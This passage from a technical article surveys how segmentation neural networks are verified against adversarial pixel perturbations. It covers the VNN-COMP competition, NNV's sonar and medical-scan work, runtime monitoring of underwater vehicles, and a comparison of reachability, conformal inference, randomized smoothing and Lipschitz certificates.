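Pal and colleagues intended their benchmark for VNN-COMP, a yearly competition in which teams run their verifiers on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost. They wrote the specifications in VNN-LIB, the competition's file format. In the 2024 dissertation, Pal still hopes the competition will use the benchmark.

The latest edition of VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers, does not include these networks, so it has no results for comparing verifiers on them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems in total, and none of them involves segmenting digits. Judging by their names, several of the benchmarks date from 2022, 2023 or 2024, so a set of problems can stay in use for years.

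The competition's format may be part of the reason, since every problem has a yes-or-no answer. A tool gets 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. If the property is that the whole mask stays the same, a verifier that proves this for 783 of 784 pixels scores no better than one that proves it for none. Making each pixel a separate problem would avoid this, but 100 MNIST images would then produce 78,400 problems, and the six-hour limit for a benchmark would leave about a quarter of a second for each.

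A threshold such as the minimum RV of 0.9 that Pal and colleagues propose would suit segmentation better. It would have been hard to express in the first version of VNN-LIB, because RV is a count over all the pixels rather than a value the network outputs, and that version did not support properties with linear arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0, released in 2026, handles both linear and nonlinear operations, so such a property may now be easier to write.

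NNV still uses the 2021 method in the competition, where it came fifth of 13 tools in 2026. On a typical problem, NNV first runs the network on a fixed number of sample inputs to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries to prove the property with relaxed reachability, then with a tighter approximation, and finally, where possible, with exact analysis.

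## From digit images to the perception of vehicles

### Pipes in sonar images

The VeriVITAL lab also applied its methods to a network meant for autonomous underwater vehicles. It worked with the defence company Northrop Grumman in the Assured Autonomy program of DARPA, the US military's research agency. *Neural Network Verification in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems (CPS)* (Johnson, 2024) describes the task as segmenting sonar data to find obstacles and targets such as pipes and cables. Sonar data can be treated as an image that the sensor acquires slowly.

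The network was a SegNet, an encoder-decoder based on the VGG family of classifiers. Its input is 100 by 512 pixels, nearly ten times as many pixels as an M2NIST image. The team trained it on synthetic and augmented data and analysed it on real sonar data, where Johnson calls its accuracy acceptable. They proved that there were no adversarial perturbations "of certain size" across the test set, though Johnson says he has "to be a little vague here".

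If the line is accurate, the lab completed proofs for a network that processes real sensor data and is larger than the digit networks, but little else follows. Johnson does not give the perturbation size, the number of test images or attacked pixels, or the rule for when a change to a mask counts as adversarial. The perturbation size matters most. Another slide in the same talk concerns whether the classifier VGG16 withstands an attack whose coefficient is at most 2 × 10⁻⁸, which changes the image by far less than one grey level. A proof for the sonar network against changes that small would be correct but almost useless to an operator. Outsiders also cannot rerun the analysis.

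### From pixels to the vehicle

Even a fully documented result would cover only the labels the network assigns to pixels. Proving that the vehicle stays safe also requires the controller, a model of how the vehicle moves, and a specification of correct perception.

NNV can already analyse a control loop in which a neural network steers a vehicle based on its state, such as its position and speed. The network computes a command u from the state x, and the vehicle moves according to x′ = f(x, u), where x′ is the rate of change of x. Starting from a set of initial states, NNV over-approximates the set of commands the network could give, then the set of states the vehicle could reach in the next control period, and repeats this for a fixed number of periods. If none of the computed states is unsafe, the modelled vehicle is safe for that long, because the over-approximations include every state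 it could reach.

When the control loop includes a camera or sonar, verification also requires knowing which images the sensor could record in each state, and the equation of motion doesn't provide that. Johnson lists perception of the environment among the things that are difficult to specify, and no formula defines which sonar pixels belong to a pipe.

Daggitt (2026) sets out how a proof about a network can fit into a proof about a system. Let N be the network, S the program around it, W a model of the physical world, and Φ the safety property of the whole. The engineer picks a property ψ of the network alone. A network verifier proves ψ(N). A proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle then proves that any function f with property ψ makes the system safe:

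for all f, ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f)))

Together the two results give Φ(W(S(N))). In Daggitt's example, ψ is the condition that |controller(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever x and y are both between −3.25 and 3.25.

For a segmentation network, ψ would have to be a property that is usable in the second proof, and a high robustness value (RV) may not be enough. Suppose a vehicle steers towards the average column of all pixels labelled "pipe". The mask has 400 such pixels, all robust, and 20 unknown background pixels that lie 250 columns to the right of the pipe's average column. In a 100 by 512 image, RV is 99.96%. But if all 20 unknown pixels become "pipe", the average moves by 20 × 250 / 420, or about 12 columns. Whether that is dangerous depends on the controller and on how close the vehicle is to the pipe. A bound on the average column would be a better ψ here than a count of robust pixels.

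### Monitoring during the mission

A design-time proof covers only the images analysed, but a vehicle at sea records new ones. According to Johnson, the accepted practice is to analyse as much as possible before deployment and monitor the system while it runs, though he concedes that no one fully knows yet what to do for machine learning components.

The lab's monitor observes how the network's commands affect the vehicle and repeatedly computes where the vehicle could be in the near future, without analysing the network itself. To keep this fast, it represents the possible states as boxes, with one interval for each variable. The algorithm can stop at any time with a valid answer and refines that answer if time remains, so engineers can guarantee that it meets a deadline on the vehicle's own computer.

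In one demonstration, an underwater vehicle follows waypoints near a pipeline and loses a thruster. The monitor projects one set of future positions for normal control and another for degraded control. A second demonstration checks whether the vehicle will stay inside a permitted area, allowing for an uncertainty of 0.025% in position, speed and heading. When a predicted box is unsafe, a behaviour tree, a structured set of rules for choosing actions, responds.

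The monitor can catch a bad command whatever caused it, including an image that no one analysed. But it needs the positions of obstacles, which in the pipeline demonstration come from sonar detections. If a segmentation network supplies the detections and misses an obstacle, the monitor will not flag a path straight through it. Runtime monitoring therefore compensates for errors in control better than for errors in perception.

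### The scaling objection

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, from December 2025, argues that formal methods work for segmentation only on "toy datasets". It says that on large networks with high-resolution images, these methods either fail to scale or give bounds too loose to be useful. As evidence, it cites the 2022 verification competition, which included only simple segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters. Massena (2026), the paper's first author, likewise says in an April 2026 presentation that only randomized smoothing, a method based on random noise, currently ensures the robustness of pixel labels for big segmentation networks.

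The lab's own tests support much of this. Hashemi and colleagues tried NNV and α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, on three segmentation networks with 5 to 15 million parameters. Both tools ran out of memory on a machine with 512 GB of RAM and 48 GB of GPU memory. In NNV's documentation, VeriVITAL reports the same failures and advises users to switch to a probabilistic method when even relaxed reachability is intractable.

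One of the attacks in those experiments changes 41,472 pixels of a 720 by 960 colour photograph, with a separate coefficient for each colour channel. An ImageStar for this attack therefore has 124,416 generators, each with about 2.1 million values. At four bytes per value, the set takes up about a terabyte of memory before it reaches the first layer.

Nearly all of those values are zero, since each generator changes a single value of the image. Tran, Choi and colleagues at the University of Florida and Toyota built a verification tool, *StarV*, that uses this in a representation called SparseImageStar, which flattens each generator into a column and stores only the nonzero entries and their positions. Convolution and average pooling work directly on the compressed form, and the tool shifts the stored positions to keep track of which pixels are neighbours. StarV verified VGG16 under attacks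 on up to 3,000 pixels on a local computer, which the team says CROWN, Marabou, DeepPoly and nnenum could not do. StarV also handles segmentation networks, but this result is for a classifier. The saving should shrink with depth, because each convolution spreads a changed pixel over its neighbours, leaving fewer zeros.

Verification has also moved from digit images to medical scans. Johnson (2024), in a slide on a separate project, reports formal verification of networks that segment multiple sclerosis lesions in 3D MRI scans, and describes it as the first for medical segmentation. Stuart and Duggirala (2025), in *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars*, extend star sets to perturbed 3D scans and propose a robustness measure for U-Nets, the standard networks in that field. They work at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, so the approach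 has spread beyond the group that started it.

The "toy datasets" objection is too sweeping for formal methods in general, but it holds for large street-scene networks under attacks on thousands of pixels. Better storage also doesn't reduce the error that builds up through the layers. The latest version of the lab's tool, presented in *NNV3* (2026), keeps the sound analysis and also offers a probabilistic mode.

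### Conformal inference

That mode uses conformal inference, a statistical method that turns random samples into a range that will contain most future samples. Hashemi and colleagues adapted it to segmentation in 2025. The basic version works as follows:

1. Choose a perturbation set and a rule for drawing images from it at random. Hashemi and colleagues assume that every image in the set is equally likely.
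2. Run the network on a first batch of perturbed images. For each score k, record the average cₖ and the largest deviation from it, τₖ.
3. Run the network on a second batch of m images, the calibration set. For each image, compute R, the largest value of |yₖ − cₖ| / τₖ over all scores yₖ.
4. Sort the m values of R and take the one at position ℓ, written R_ℓ.
5. Bound each score by cₖ ± τₖR_ℓ, and compare the resulting intervals at each pixel to label it robust, non-robust or unknown.

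If a score averages 2, deviates by at most 0.5 in the first batch, and R_ℓ is 1.2, the score's interval runs from 1.4 to 2.6.

Most of the experiments use m = 8,000 and ℓ = 7,999, so the bounds leave out only the most extreme calibration image. A perturbed image is "rare" here if its R is in the top 0.1% of all possible draws. The bounds are too narrow only if the calibration set contains at most one rare image. The expected number is eight, so the probability of this is about 0.3%. The bounds therefore hold, with 99.7% confidence, for at least 99.9% of random perturbations of the original image.

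Step 3 takes the maximum over all scores, so the guarantee holds for every pixel at once. If each of the 691,200 pixels in a 720 by 960 image instead had its own 0.1% chance of failure, those chances would add up to more than 100%, which is useless as a bound.

The basic version produces a box, which fits poorly when scores rise and fall together. NNV's *Probabilistic Verification Theory* describes training a small ReLU network to imitate the large one, computing the small network's reachable set with star sets, and applying conformal inference only to the difference between the two networks' outputs. Adding the resulting error box to the star set gives a tighter bound if the imitation is good. In another version, Hashemi and colleagues find the few directions in which the scores vary most and draw a convex region around the first batch's outputs in those directions. They then project each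 new output onto that region and calibrate on the distance it moved.

They tested this version on BiSeNet, a network with 12.5 million parameters, using CamVid, a dataset of urban driving scenes. They attacked up to 6% of the pixels, and a run took 18.3 minutes on average, though NNV's documentation gives 9 minutes for the same model. For one image, they checked the bounds against a million new random perturbations. About three fell outside, while the guarantee would allow 1,000. The observed ranges were on average about half as wide as the computed ones, so the bounds were conservative but not extremely loose.

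A small share of random perturbations can include every perturbation an attacker would want. With 124,416 independent coefficients, the chance that a uniform draw puts all of them in the darker half of their range is 1 in 2^124,416. The samples will never include such an image, but an attacker can construct one. If that image changes the label of a "robust" pixel, the guarantee still holds, because the image belongs to the 0.1% left uncovered. Hashemi and colleagues leave an extension to worst-case distributions for future work.

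### Randomized smoothing

Fischer, Baader and Vechev introduced SegCertify in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021). It also uses random samples, but its guarantee covers every perturbation up to a certain size. SegCertify adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, runs the network on each copy, and takes the most common label at each pixel. If that label's probability is at least τ, it cannot change for any image within a distance

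r = σΦ⁻¹(τ)

of the original, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Distance here is the ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the summed squared changes. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, r is 0.169. The method abstains at pixels where it can't establish the required probability, and a statistical correction limits the chance of even one false certificate in the whole image. AdaptiveCertify, a later variant, abstains less often because it can fall back on a coarser class, such as "vehicle" instead of "car".

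The certificate applies only to the smoothed network, meaning the original network combined with the noise and the vote. To get this guarantee, an operator has to run the network many times for each image.

Hashemi and colleagues compared the methods on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, using a network with 65.9 million parameters. The basic version of conformal inference, with 921 calibration images and 99% coverage, took 210 seconds and left fewer than 0.08% of pixels without a certificate. They list figures of 7% to 39% for SegCertify and 5% to 28% for AdaptiveCertify.

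These percentages don't show which method is better. At the largest radius, 0.82, a random perturbation is spread over 6.3 million colour values and changes a typical value by less than a tenth of a grey level. Almost any network would keep almost all its labels under such noise. SegCertify's certificate at the same radius also covers an attacker who changes a single colour value by about 210 grey levels. This certificate requires SegCertify to add noise with a standard deviation of half the brightness range, and it abstains where the labels aren't stable enough under that noise.

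### Lipschitz bounds

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates* takes a third approach, which is to train a network that is easy to certify. A network is L-Lipschitz if changing the input by a distance ε never changes the output by more than Lε. The paper constrains every layer of a DeepLabV3-like network so that L is known in advance. A pixel's label is then safe up to a distance of

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

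The attacker's limit ε applies to the whole image, so the paper also bounds how many pixels can fail together. It adds up the squared safe distances, starting with the smallest, and counts how many it can add before the sum exceeds ε². Suppose three pixels have safe distances of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.09, and ε is 0.1. Each could fail on its own, so none would count towards RV. But 0.06² + 0.08² equals 0.1², so at most two can fail at once.

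On Cityscapes, the network is certified to label at least 81.8% of pixels correctly on average under any change of up to 0.1, and 77.3% at 0.17. Certification takes about 0.1 seconds per image, compared with about a minute for SegCertify. The bounds can be very loose, because the calculation assumes that every output change of the allowed size is possible. On endoscopy images, the guarantee is only that the network misses at most 61% of polyp pixels at ε = 0.1. The method also can't certify an existing network, and according to the paper, its networks struggle to match the best smoothed ones when those use many noise samples.

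### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | Perturbations covered | Network covered | Role of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed reachability | Every image in the perturbation set | The original | None |
| Conformal inference | Most random draws from the set (99.9% on CamVid) | The original | The bounds may be too narrow (0.3% on CamVid) |
| Randomized smoothing | Every image within distance r | The smoothed version | A certificate may be false, with a probability the user sets |
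| Lipschitz bounds | Every image within distance ε | One trained under the constraint | None |

The sets in the second column also differ in size. If every attacked colour value in the CamVid experiment changed by the stated 5/255, the image would move by a distance of 6.9. This is about 40 times 0.17, the largest distance in the Cityscapes results for Lipschitz networks. A Lipschitz certificate at 0.17 therefore doesn't cover the CamVid attack, although it does cover changes to pixels that the attack doesn't change.

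For a vehicle, the choice of method depends on the hazard. Conformal inference suits sensor noise if the random draws resemble the noise the sensor produces. Only the other three methods give a relevant guarantee against a deliberate attacker. None of the four handles scenes unlike the training data. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* (2026) instead uses conformal calibration to control a network's prediction errors in autonomous navigation. This is closer to the specification of correct perception needed for a system proof, but it does not address worst-case perturbations.

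A method must be fast to join the runtime monitor. Conformal inference runs the network hundreds or thousands of times for each image, so it is feasible only before deployment. A Lipschitz network could certify each new image as it arrives, because one version of the paper's bound compares labels with the network's own clean output and needs no ground truth. The vehicle could then slow down or surface when too few pixels are certifiably stable.
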